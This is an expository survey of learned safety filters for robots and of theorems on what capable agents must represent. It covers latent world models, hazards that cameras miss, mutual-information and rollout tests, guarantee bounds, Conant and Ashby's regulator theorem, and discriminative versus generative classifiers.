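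### Building a filter on camera images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It would be very hard to write equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets, so their filter learned from 1,300 recorded attempts, some of which ended in spills. It has four parts:

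1. An encoder turns camera images into a representation z, which is a long list of numbers.
2. A transition model predicts the next z from the current z and the robot's action. The encoder and transition model together are called a world model.
3. A classifier, trained on images that the researchers labelled by hand, gives each z a score, which is negative if it indicates a failure.
4. A safety value gives the lowest score that will occur if the robot responds as well as possible from now on.

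The safety value is calculated like the car's reachability value, but from the classifier's score instead of the distance to an obstacle. Before each action, the filter predicts the next z. If the value of that z is above a small threshold, the robot goes ahead with the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value.

The value can signal a failure long before the classifier does. In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one 28-step sequence, the value was negative by step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at the end, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20%. With the Skittles, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a robot that had learned from unsafe demonstrations.

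Nakamura and colleagues also tested a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Of 250 starting points from which the vehicle could stay safe, it stayed safe from 240 with the image-based filter and from 246 with a filter that received the true state. In this test, the images showed the obstacle clearly. The researchers say that, in general, the robot can be guaranteed only to try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

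### One representation, one verdict

Suppose a pan of wax looks the same at 65°C as at 75°C, and the wax must stay below 72°C. If the encoder maps both pans to the same z, the filter has to treat them the same way. Either the hotter pan stays on the hotplate and overheats, or the robot lifts the cooler pan needlessly. Li and Shen measured this information gap for single choices, and a better classifier or a different threshold can't close it.

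A world model learns its own variables, and temperature may not be among them. An agent with a full belief about the temperature might be no better informed, but it would at least assign some probability to 75°C. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes this as the difference between known unknowns and "unknown unknowns".

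A learned representation can omit the hazard because the camera never recorded it or because the encoder discarded that information. A different encoder can help only in the second case.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

Kim and colleagues tested two hazards that an ordinary camera can't fully reveal. In the first, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72°C. One filter used only an ordinary camera, while another also used an infrared camera, which measures heat. In 20 trials with each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it 85% of the time. The researchers call this an estimation gap, because the ordinary camera's images don't show whether the wax is too hot now.

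In the second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could see spilled grains but not rice inside the bottle. A touch sensor on the gripper partly indicated whether the bottle was full. This filter predicted the outcome of the next 16 steps of the robot's plan and compared the highest probability of a spill with a limit. It did not use a long-run safety value.

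The researchers turned off the limit for 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the models' predictions. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with the touch sensor did so only once. The camera-only model has a prediction gap, meaning it can detect a spill once it happens but can't reliably predict one.

In one simulation, a filter learned to keep a failure out of the camera's view instead of preventing it. A vehicle started in a hot area and had to leave before it overheated, but the camera could show the damage only after the vehicle left. A filter with infrared drove the vehicle out, while the camera-only filter kept it in the hot area, where it overheated without the camera ever showing a failure.

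### Measuring what the representation contains

Kim and colleagues propose two tests that developers can run before using a filter. The first estimates mutual information, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", X is the encoded observation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Dividing by H(Y) gives a score between 0, when the encoded observation contains no information about the label, and 1, when it determines the label. The researchers estimated the score by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output. This gives a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more information.

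| Task and sensors | Mutual information (0 to 1) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax: infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax: both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice: camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice: touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice: both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The camera's accuracy for the wax is 0.870, which is high only because most of the examples are safe. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe examples equally, is 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The mutual information is also low, at 0.221.

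The camera scores 0.962 for the rice, even though the camera-only model failed to predict most spills. The label records whether rice has already spilled, which the camera can see, so the score doesn't measure whether the image can be used to predict the effect of the next movement.

The second test, a rollout, is meant to cover this. The model receives three time steps of observations, predicts the next 16 without further observations, and classifies the results. In the wax task, the camera-only model wrongly predicted a failure in 14.9% of samples, compared with 0.4% for the model that also had infrared. The reported F1 scores are 0.899 and 0.986, but they are hard to interpret because they treat "safe" as the outcome to detect. About 90% of the samples were safe, so a model that always predicted "safe" would score about 0.947 and miss every failure.

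In the rice task, the rollout test barely distinguished the two models either. Their F1 scores were 0.988 and 0.991, and they missed failures in 1.5% and 1.4% of samples. Many of the samples were probably easy, for instance because rice was already on the plate. The difference showed up only in samples where the models disagreed, and there the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. To find out whether a filter can anticipate spills, developers should therefore test it on the moments just before a spill.

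### Why good images and high scores can mislead

A world model can reproduce camera images of wax without representing temperature, because the images don't depend on temperature until the wax visibly melts. Even a visible hazard may have little effect on the training error, which averages over the whole image. Suppose an obstacle covers 10 of an image's 16,384 pixels, and the model replaces it with background that differs in brightness by half the full range. The mean squared error rises by 10 × 0.5² ÷ 16,384, or about 0.00015.

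Some world models learn to predict the next representation instead of reconstructing images. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that this training can reach zero prediction error even when the representation omits the system's unstable modes. These are patterns of motion that grow unless a controller corrects them, such as a pole tipping over. In their construction, the encoder keeps only the stable part of the system, which the model can predict without error because it evolves independently of the unstable part. A common extra training term that keeps the representations spread out doesn't prevent this.

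As a remedy, Toso and colleagues also train the model to infer each of the robot's actions from the representations before and after it. For linear systems, they prove that if the model does this perfectly and the actions are varied enough, the representation preserves everything the actions can affect within a set number of steps. But some hazards are beyond the robot's control. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that training of this general kind can discard facts that the agent can't influence but needs to know. For example, a self-driving car can't change a traffic light but has to know the light's colour.

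High mutual information doesn't guarantee safety either, because it is an average and can hide rare hazards. Suppose 10% of states are unsafe, and the representation identifies 99% of them but encodes the other 1% exactly like safe states. Its mutual information score is about 0.98, higher than any in the table, yet the filter cannot detect the remaining hazards.

The kind of information a representation keeps also matters. Rakelly and colleagues give a four-state example in which a representation maximizes the mutual information between one state and the next but merges two states that require different actions. An agent that relies on it earns half the achievable reward.

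### Extra sensors in training, and a stricter limit

Safe control is possible even when the score is low. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its mutual information score was 0.15, because the camera couldn't detect heat, yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

| Sensors in use | Images reconstructed in training | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
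|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Camera and infrared | Camera and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Camera | Camera and infrared | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The limit of 72°C corresponds to a brightness of 0.75. The original camera-only filter intervened well below the limit on average, but its action usually left the pan on the hotplate. The new model apparently learned from the infrared images in training that lifting the pan cools it. It still couldn't detect the current temperature, so it tended to intervene earlier and less consistently than the filter with infrared. If brightness rises linearly with temperature, as the researchers' figures suggest, it intervened at about 67°C on average, compared with 71°C for the filter with infrared. The pan always had to be lifted eventually, so even a robot that lifted it immediately would have scored 100%.

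In the rice experiment, the researchers kept the models and changed the limit on the predicted probability of a spill. They set the limits with conformal prediction, the method Hu used to certify a safety rate. Using 50 movements that had caused spills, they chose a limit for each model that should let through at most 12% of such movements. The limit was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

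With a full bottle, each filter then allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials (14%), close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the camera-only filter still couldn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones, so it had to block most harmless movements too.

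### When a guarantee carries over to the physical robot

A designer can sometimes prove that a representation will stay within a safe region, for example with a control barrier function. The proof is useful only if it also covers the physical system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that it does if the barrier leaves a margin for the transition model's error and the region excludes every representation that an unsafe physical state could produce.

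In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) ask what happens when safe and unsafe states share representations. Suppose a robot's representation includes the position of its arm but not v, how far its motor is above normal temperature. The arm is still, while the motor heats up at a rate of 0.5 and cools at a rate of a × v. At the start, v is at most 0.8. The filter reports a constant safety margin of 0.5, but the true margin is 0.5 − 0.5v. The figures come from the paper's example, though the motor is only an illustration.

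| Cooling constant a | Highest v | Lowest true margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Approaches 2 | Approaches −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 or below | No limit | No limit | 0.5 |

The representation has zero mutual information with v in all of these cases. The danger depends on how v behaves over time, which mutual information doesn't measure.

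When v is bounded, a guarantee is still possible. Mootz and colleagues define the "fiber defect" D as the largest amount by which the true margin can fall between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same representation. If the reported margin is never higher than the true margin at the reference state, then

true margin ≥ reported margin − D

With a = 0.8 and v = 0 as the reference, D is 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. If the transition model is imperfect, the reported margin may fall below zero by up to Lγ ÷ α, where γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the representation, L is how steeply the barrier changes with the representation, and α is the constant in the barrier condition. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build allowances for both D and Lγ ÷ α into the barrier.

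No guarantee is possible when the missing quantity is invisible, keeps growing and can reduce safety without limit. Watching for prediction errors wouldn't help in this example, because the transition model predicts its representation perfectly and still omits the hazard. Two published methods address unreliable predictions, which is a different problem. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, make a filter more cautious when its world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat an action as unsafe when several predictions disagree too much.

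Memory helps only if the missing quantity affects something the representation includes. If a hot motor moved the arm slightly, the filter could estimate v from the arm's motion. But if each unit of v changed the arm's speed by only 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured speed would cause an error of 0.1 in v.

For linear systems with a linear safety margin, Mootz and colleagues turn this into a test that designers can apply before training a filter. Every pattern of motion that the representation can never reveal must either die out on its own or have no effect on the safety margin. If the visible part of the system and the starting states are bounded, passing this test ensures that D is finite. The test doesn't apply to hidden patterns on the border between growth and decay.

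They also trained 60 small encoders for a cart that balances a pole on a track, where safety means staying on the track. Half of the encoders had the extra training goal of making the cart's position recoverable from the representation. This reduced the median estimate of D from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where the true margin is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra goal still had a region in which the estimated bound implied safety, compared with none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

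The transition model's error would not have revealed this difference, because it was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the extra goal. But 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment shows which designs could support a guarantee but doesn't show which ones crash. The researchers estimated the margins from samples, so even the successful cases aren't proofs of safety. The encoders also received the cart's physical state instead of images.

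### How much caution does a representation force?

Computing D requires the true state, which developers often don't have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. They sort the records into cells with similar representations and actions. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

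Suppose there are 100 safe actions in three cells. The first cell contains 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second contains 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and the third contains 20 safe actions and 19 hazards. A filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole, and that accepts no hazards, has to refuse the second and third cells. It therefore refuses 50 safe actions, an overlap of 50%.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs for a safety filter in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block sits in a random place and is visible only in the camera images. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. In the first design, the safety labels train only a classifier on top of a finished world model. In the second, they also help train the world model. In the third, they train a separate safety encoder, and the world model stays unchanged. The researchers calibrated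 all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

They also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 96–97% | 0% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
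| World model's training | 94–96% | 10% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The world model's representation did not retain the block, although the block was in its input images. Mootz and colleagues had trained the model with Toso and colleagues' proposed remedy, which preserves what the robot's actions can affect, but the ball can't move the block.

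The table also shows that a filter calibrated to an average failure rate can still fail much more often on the one hazard that its representation omits. The classifier-only filter met the 2% target across all hazards but accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused.

The overlap depends on how finely the representations are grouped into cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%. If every record had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, just as a lookup table could eliminate the information gap in Li and Shen's study. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every cell size tested, but the order of the other two designs changed.

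Lost information doesn't explain all the differences in refusals. A classifier that received the full state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the separate encoder. The full state contains at least as much information as the encoder's representation, so the classifier must have used it less well. The separate encoder also had a different type of network and a much shorter representation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the labels enter.

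The researchers then ran the planner with each filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short of it | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Classifier only | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model's training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns cover the 109 runs in which the goal was reachable, and the last two cover all 150. With the separate encoder, the ball reached the goal as often as with no filter and collided far less often. But it hit something in 7% of runs, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two learned designs, which often stopped the ball before it could hit anything. The researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't cover the actions a planner chooses to reach a goal.

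## Do many possible decisions force an agent to keep the full belief?

A summary can be detailed enough for the decisions its designer had in mind but too coarse for others. Suppose the machine from the earlier examples gets a new setting, "run hard", which is more dangerous than "run" only if the machine is hot.

| Action | Violation if cool | Violation if warm | Violation if hot | Risk under belief A | Risk under belief B |
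|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Run hard | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.070 | 0.055 |

With a limit of 0.06, the agent may run the machine under either belief but may run it hard only under belief B. An agent that stored only the risk of "run", 0.055, can't tell which belief it held. If belief B is three times as common as belief A, the average risk of running hard is about 0.059. The agent would therefore run the machine hard every time, including under belief A, where the risk is 0.07.

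### How quickly the need for information grows

With the limit fixed, the two actions divide the triangle of possible beliefs into three regions. Both actions are acceptable in 4% of the triangle, only "run" is acceptable in another 2%, and neither is acceptable in the rest. The agent needs to remember only which region its belief is in.

Each further yes-or-no decision of this kind adds a straight line across the triangle, and k lines create at most 1 + k + k(k − 1) ÷ 2 regions. Ten decisions create at most 56 regions, and a hundred create at most 5,051, which an agent can label with 13 bits. A world with more states allows more regions, but the agent never needs more than one bit per decision. An agent facing a finite list of such decisions therefore never needs to tell apart every belief in the triangle.

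If the limit can also change, the agent needs the risks themselves. The two risks determine the full belief. Their difference is 0.3 times the probability that the machine is hot, so the agent can calculate that probability and then use either risk to find the probability that the machine is warm.

In a world with n states, it can take up to n − 1 risks to determine the full belief. With 20 yes-or-no facts, that is more than a million risks, so an agent could know the exact risks of a thousand actions and still be far from knowing the full belief.

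### A decision for every pair of beliefs

If an agent might face any decision at all, its summary has to determine the full belief. Any two different beliefs assign different probabilities to some state. If an action causes a violation only in that state, and the risk limit lies between the two probabilities, the action is acceptable under one belief and too risky under the other. An agent whose summary is the same for both beliefs would therefore get one of the cases wrong. For beliefs A and B, one example is an action that causes a violation only when the machine is hot, with a risk limit of 0.03.

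Blackwell's theorem generalises this to any two sources of information about the state. One source is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when someone with only the first could imitate the second by adding random noise that doesn't depend on the state. For example, someone with a perfect thermometer can imitate any less accurate one.

By Blackwell's theorem, a summary is as useful as the history for every decision only if the agent could use the summary to generate an imitation history with the right probabilities in every state. The number of heads in ten tosses meets this condition for questions about a coin's bias. Someone who knows only that there were seven heads can put seven heads and three tails in random order, and the result is statistically indistinguishable from the real sequence, whatever the bias.

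Many sources can't be ranked in this way. Suppose a machine can be cool, warm or hot, and one sensor shows only whether it is hot while another shows only whether it is cool. The first is better for an action that is dangerous only when the machine is hot, and the second is better for an action that is dangerous whenever the machine isn't cool. Neither sensor's reading can be reproduced from the other's, so a designer has to know which decision the sensor will be used for before choosing one.

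### What did Conant and Ashby prove?

These results describe what an agent needs to do well on every decision. Researchers in agent foundations, who study what capable agents must have in common, ask whether success at a more limited set of tasks also requires an agent to model the world. They often start from a theorem that the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

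In their setup, a system event and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, meaning that the outcome is as predictable as it can be. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulator chooses its action as a function of the system event. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that, for some system event, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Always choosing the outcome that is more common overall would make the probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy. A successful regulator therefore never mixes outcomes in this way.
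2. Any remaining randomness is between actions that have the same outcome. Removing it changes nothing, so the simplest regulator always takes the same action in response to the same event.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a "model" of the system, and conclude that a successful and efficient brain must model its environment. But the function from the system's state to the regulator's action can be constant, so a controller that vents the machine at every step, whatever its temperature, would count as a model of the machine if constant venting minimised the entropy.

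The theorem is weaker than its title suggests in other ways. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". Their proof also lets the action depend directly on the system event, so the regulator has nothing to infer. A predictable outcome may also be a bad one, since a controller that always destroyed the machine would produce an outcome with zero entropy. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), an online essay, calls the result correct but trivial.

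### Storing information before the problem is known

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the argument in two stages. He first gives the regulator incomplete data about the state and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two sets of data lead to the same belief, the regulator faces the same problem in both cases, so it has no reason to act differently. Its action therefore depends only on the belief.

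This also holds for minimising entropy, which Wentworth wasn't sure about. A regulator that responds differently to two sets of data that lead to the same belief is in effect randomising between two responses. If the responses lead to different distributions of outcomes, the mixture has higher entropy than at least one of the responses would have alone. If they lead to the same distribution, the regulator doesn't need to vary its response.

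This first result describes only behaviour. An agent that stores "run" or "vent" satisfies it without keeping the belief. In the second stage, Wentworth therefore splits the task. The regulator receives some data, decides what to remember, and only then learns which problem it has to solve. He shows that its memory must be equivalent to the full belief under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
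2. Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it decides.
3. The regulator stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. For any two different beliefs that the earlier data could produce, at least one possible later problem has a different optimal action under each.

The fourth condition requires the regulator to store different values for different beliefs, and the third requires it to store the same value whenever the belief is the same. Each belief therefore has exactly one memory value of its own.

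Suppose the machine's controller can have only two beliefs, A and B, and will later learn whether its choice is between "run" and "vent" or between "run hard" and "vent". The second choice separates the beliefs, so the conditions can be met. But the controller needs only one bit, which records whether its belief is A or B. Anyone who knows the code can work out all three probabilities from that bit, even though the memory contains no list of probabilities.

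If every belief in the triangle is possible, the same two choices no longer meet the fourth condition, and storing which of the three regions the belief is in is enough. Without the second condition, the controller could take a perfect temperature reading after it learns the problem, and wouldn't need to remember anything. Without the third, it could keep its whole history.

### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

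In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study a deterministic agent and environment. The agent succeeds if, from some set of starting conditions, the two stay within a "good set" forever. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment, updating them consistently, and always believing that its goal is currently met. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to face several problems.

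Like a belief support, these beliefs contain no probabilities. Suppose each run heats a machine by exactly one degree, and a controller counts the runs and vents the machine after three. When the counter shows 2, an observer can say the controller "believes" the machine is two degrees above its starting temperature.

The construction works for every successful regulator, even a very simple one. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can attribute a belief to it, but the belief never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and say one needn't take it seriously. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one would have a much more informative model than the doorstop. The theorem therefore shows that one can describe any successful regulator in terms of beliefs, but not how much information it must store.

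### Can a capable agent avoid learning how the world works?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) conclude that agents that can achieve a wide range of goals do need one.

They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

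Under these assumptions, an outsider can estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the outsider wants to know how often a run turns a cool machine warm. They ask the agent to run a cool machine 100 times and to commit, with its first action, to one of two outcomes: at most k of the runs will warm the machine, or more than k will. If the true probability is 0.1, about ten runs will warm it, so a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below ten and "at most k" when k is well above ten. The outsider can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent's choice changes.

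The table shows the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 10%.

| True transition probability | Goals with up to 101 sub-goals | Goals with up to 10,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

The errors for the rarer transition are smaller but matter more. With 101 sub-goals, the error can be almost five times the true probability, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents don't have to learn such rare transitions. If the rare event is a machine overheating, omitting it could matter most for safety.

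The guarantee also fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a model, because its choices put no useful limit on the transition probabilities. It can succeed by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely that is. Longer goals require the agent to know more, because it has to compare a probability with many values of k.

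The researchers also tested agents that violated their assumptions. In random simulated worlds with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimated transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. The worlds were small, and each agent had trained on data from the world it was tested in.

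In all these cases, the outsider recovers the transition function, not a belief about the current state. The agents in the theorem can see the state, so they don't need a belief about it. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts.

### What changes when the state is hidden?

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and can't see the true state. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best achievable chance of success, so it could meet a weaker standard without knowing anything. The error bound is also looser. With a failure rate of 10%, goals of 201 sub-goals and a true probability of 0.1, it is about 0.054, compared with 0.032 under the original theorem.

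Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. The agent's only informed decision is its first action, which chooses between the two outcomes. After that it can move at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually pass through every state.

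The agent makes that choice before it has any history to summarise, so the theorem is about knowledge of how the world works and doesn't show that the agent must remember what has happened. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

### When must memory keep two histories apart?

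*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with memory directly. Nayebi gives the agent a series of tests. Each test specifies some future actions and an event the agent might observe, such as an alarm during the next two runs. The agent bets on whether the event will happen. Its regret is how far its success rate falls below the best achievable rate, as a proportion of that best rate. The theorems limit only average regret, so the agent can do badly on some tests. They also allow the agent to act at random.

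Plain bets reveal little about probabilities, because the best bet is "alarm" whether an alarm has probability 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that two worlds can have different probabilities like these and still have the same best bet on every test, so we can't determine an agent's predictions from its bets, even if it always makes the best one.

Adding thresholds solves this problem. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.7 should reject every lottery with a lower chance and accept every one with a higher chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the proportion that it rejects estimates its probability, and the mean squared error is at most

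2 × average regret + 1 ÷ (4K²)

With 100 lotteries and an average regret of 0.5%, this allows a typical error of about 0.1, which is larger than the risk limit of 0.06 in the machine example. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.01 would require an average regret below 0.004%.

An agent is forced to have accurate probabilities when it must compare the same probability with many thresholds. This doesn't require long-term planning, since each of these bets is a single decision. A machine controller whose risk limit often changed would need accurate probabilities for the same reason.

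Nayebi's theorem about memory again uses plain bets. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and the latest observation is the same in both. An agent whose memory merges the histories must bet the same way after each. It has no regret in one case and a regret of 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9) in the other, for an average of 44%. If such conflicts make up a tenth of the tests, the agent's average regret is at least 4.4%, so an agent with lower regret can't be merging these histories.

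The theorem doesn't require an agent to separate histories that call for the same bet. Nayebi shows that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and keep only the distinctions that affect confident bets, their memories must match, apart from the labels. But this shared memory can be much coarser than the full belief.

### Rare hazards and nearly perfect scores

This matters for safety because the relevant probabilities are usually small. Suppose an agent bets on whether a violation will occur when the machine runs hard. The risk is 0.07 under belief A and 0.055 under belief B, so the best plain bet is "no violation" under both. An agent could place every such bet correctly and still be unable to tell when running hard exceeds the limit.

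Threshold bets can separate the two beliefs, but merging them causes very little regret. Suppose the agent chooses between betting on "no violation" and each of 100 lotteries, with chances of 0.005, 0.015 and so on to 0.995. The probability of no violation is 0.93 under belief A and 0.945 under belief B, so merging the beliefs causes a mistake only for the lottery with a chance of 0.935. If the beliefs are equally common, an agent that merges them can keep its average regret on these bets to about 0.003%.

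The low score is partly justified, because a risk of 0.07 isn't much worse than one of 0.055. But regret in these theorems counts every failure equally. An agent that could otherwise succeed every time would still succeed 99.9% of the time if it ignored a one-in-a-thousand hazard, whether that hazard would spoil a batch of wax or kill someone. A designer would need tests that weight failures by the harm they cause before concluding from good performance that an agent tracks rare hazards.

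Nayebi's conditions also rule out tests in which one answer is almost always right, because an agent could do well on them by always giving that answer. Tests for rare hazards are naturally like this.

### Information that an agent has but cannot readily use

Even when these theorems apply, they show only that someone could work out a model or a set of predictions from the agent's choices or memory. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent that stores its entire history has all the information in the full belief, but may never have calculated any probabilities from that history.

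Extracting the information can take a lot of work. Nayebi notes that the number of goals the original method needs is proportional to n × the number of actions × the square of the number of states. With 20 states, five actions and an n of 100, that is about 200,000 goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could use models extracted from capable agents to check whether plans are safe. Transition probabilities stay the same, so a developer could extract them in advance. But the current belief changes with every observation, so a safety filter that relied on threshold bets would have to question the agent again before each action.

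Li and Shen's accessibility gap measures a similar problem, in which a controller has the right information but can't use it. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know a lot about its environment but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal that knowledge. Researchers might still find it in the agent's internal activations.

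## Is it better to learn the risk directly or to estimate the state first?

The theorems on general agents describe what a successful agent must know, but not how it should learn it. Suppose a designer has only records of a machine's past runs, and doesn't know how the machine heats up, how reliable its sensors are or how often each temperature leads to a violation. The designer can train a model to predict violations directly from recent readings and the proposed action. Or the designer can learn how the hidden state behaves, have the agent keep a belief about it, and calculate the risk from that belief.

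### Vapnik's advice

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, favoured the direct approach. He wrote in 1998 that, when learning to classify, one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step" (quoted in Ng and Jordan, 2001, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*).

A model of the whole state has to describe many things that don't affect the risk. If a machine is dangerous only above 90°C, learning exactly how it behaves between 20°C and 40°C is wasted effort. That effort can also make the risk estimate worse, because a simple model that fits the common temperatures well may fit the rare, dangerous ones badly.

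The main argument against Vapnik's advice is that the more general problem can be easier to learn, because every run provides data on how the machine heats up but only a few runs contain a violation. A general model can also handle a missing sensor reading better, and a designer can reuse it when the task changes.

### Two ways to train a classifier

Ng and Jordan tested the advice on naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes is generative, which means it learns how common each class is and what the inputs look like within each class, then applies Bayes' rule. It is called "naive" because it assumes the inputs are independent within each class. Logistic regression is discriminative, which means it learns the probability of each class directly from the inputs, using a weighted sum. When every input is a yes-or-no fact, both methods separate the classes with the same kind of linear boundary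 and differ only in how they choose it.

Naive Bayes can make large errors because it assumes that sensor readings are independent, given whether a violation occurs. Suppose violations occur in 1 in 1,000 runs, and a sensor gives a high reading before 90% of violations but only 1% of safe runs. After a high reading, the probability of a violation is about 8%. If a second sensor always copies the first, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gives a probability of 89%. Logistic regression can correct for this by giving each sensor half the weight.

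Ng and Jordan prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, while naive Bayes can come close to its own final error rate with a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 multiplies the number for logistic regression by 100 and only doubles the number for naive Bayes.

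Naive Bayes learns faster because it estimates the frequency of each input separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples are enough to keep many estimates accurate at once. The small errors that remain leave the predictions mostly unchanged only if a reasonable share of the inputs carry information about the class.

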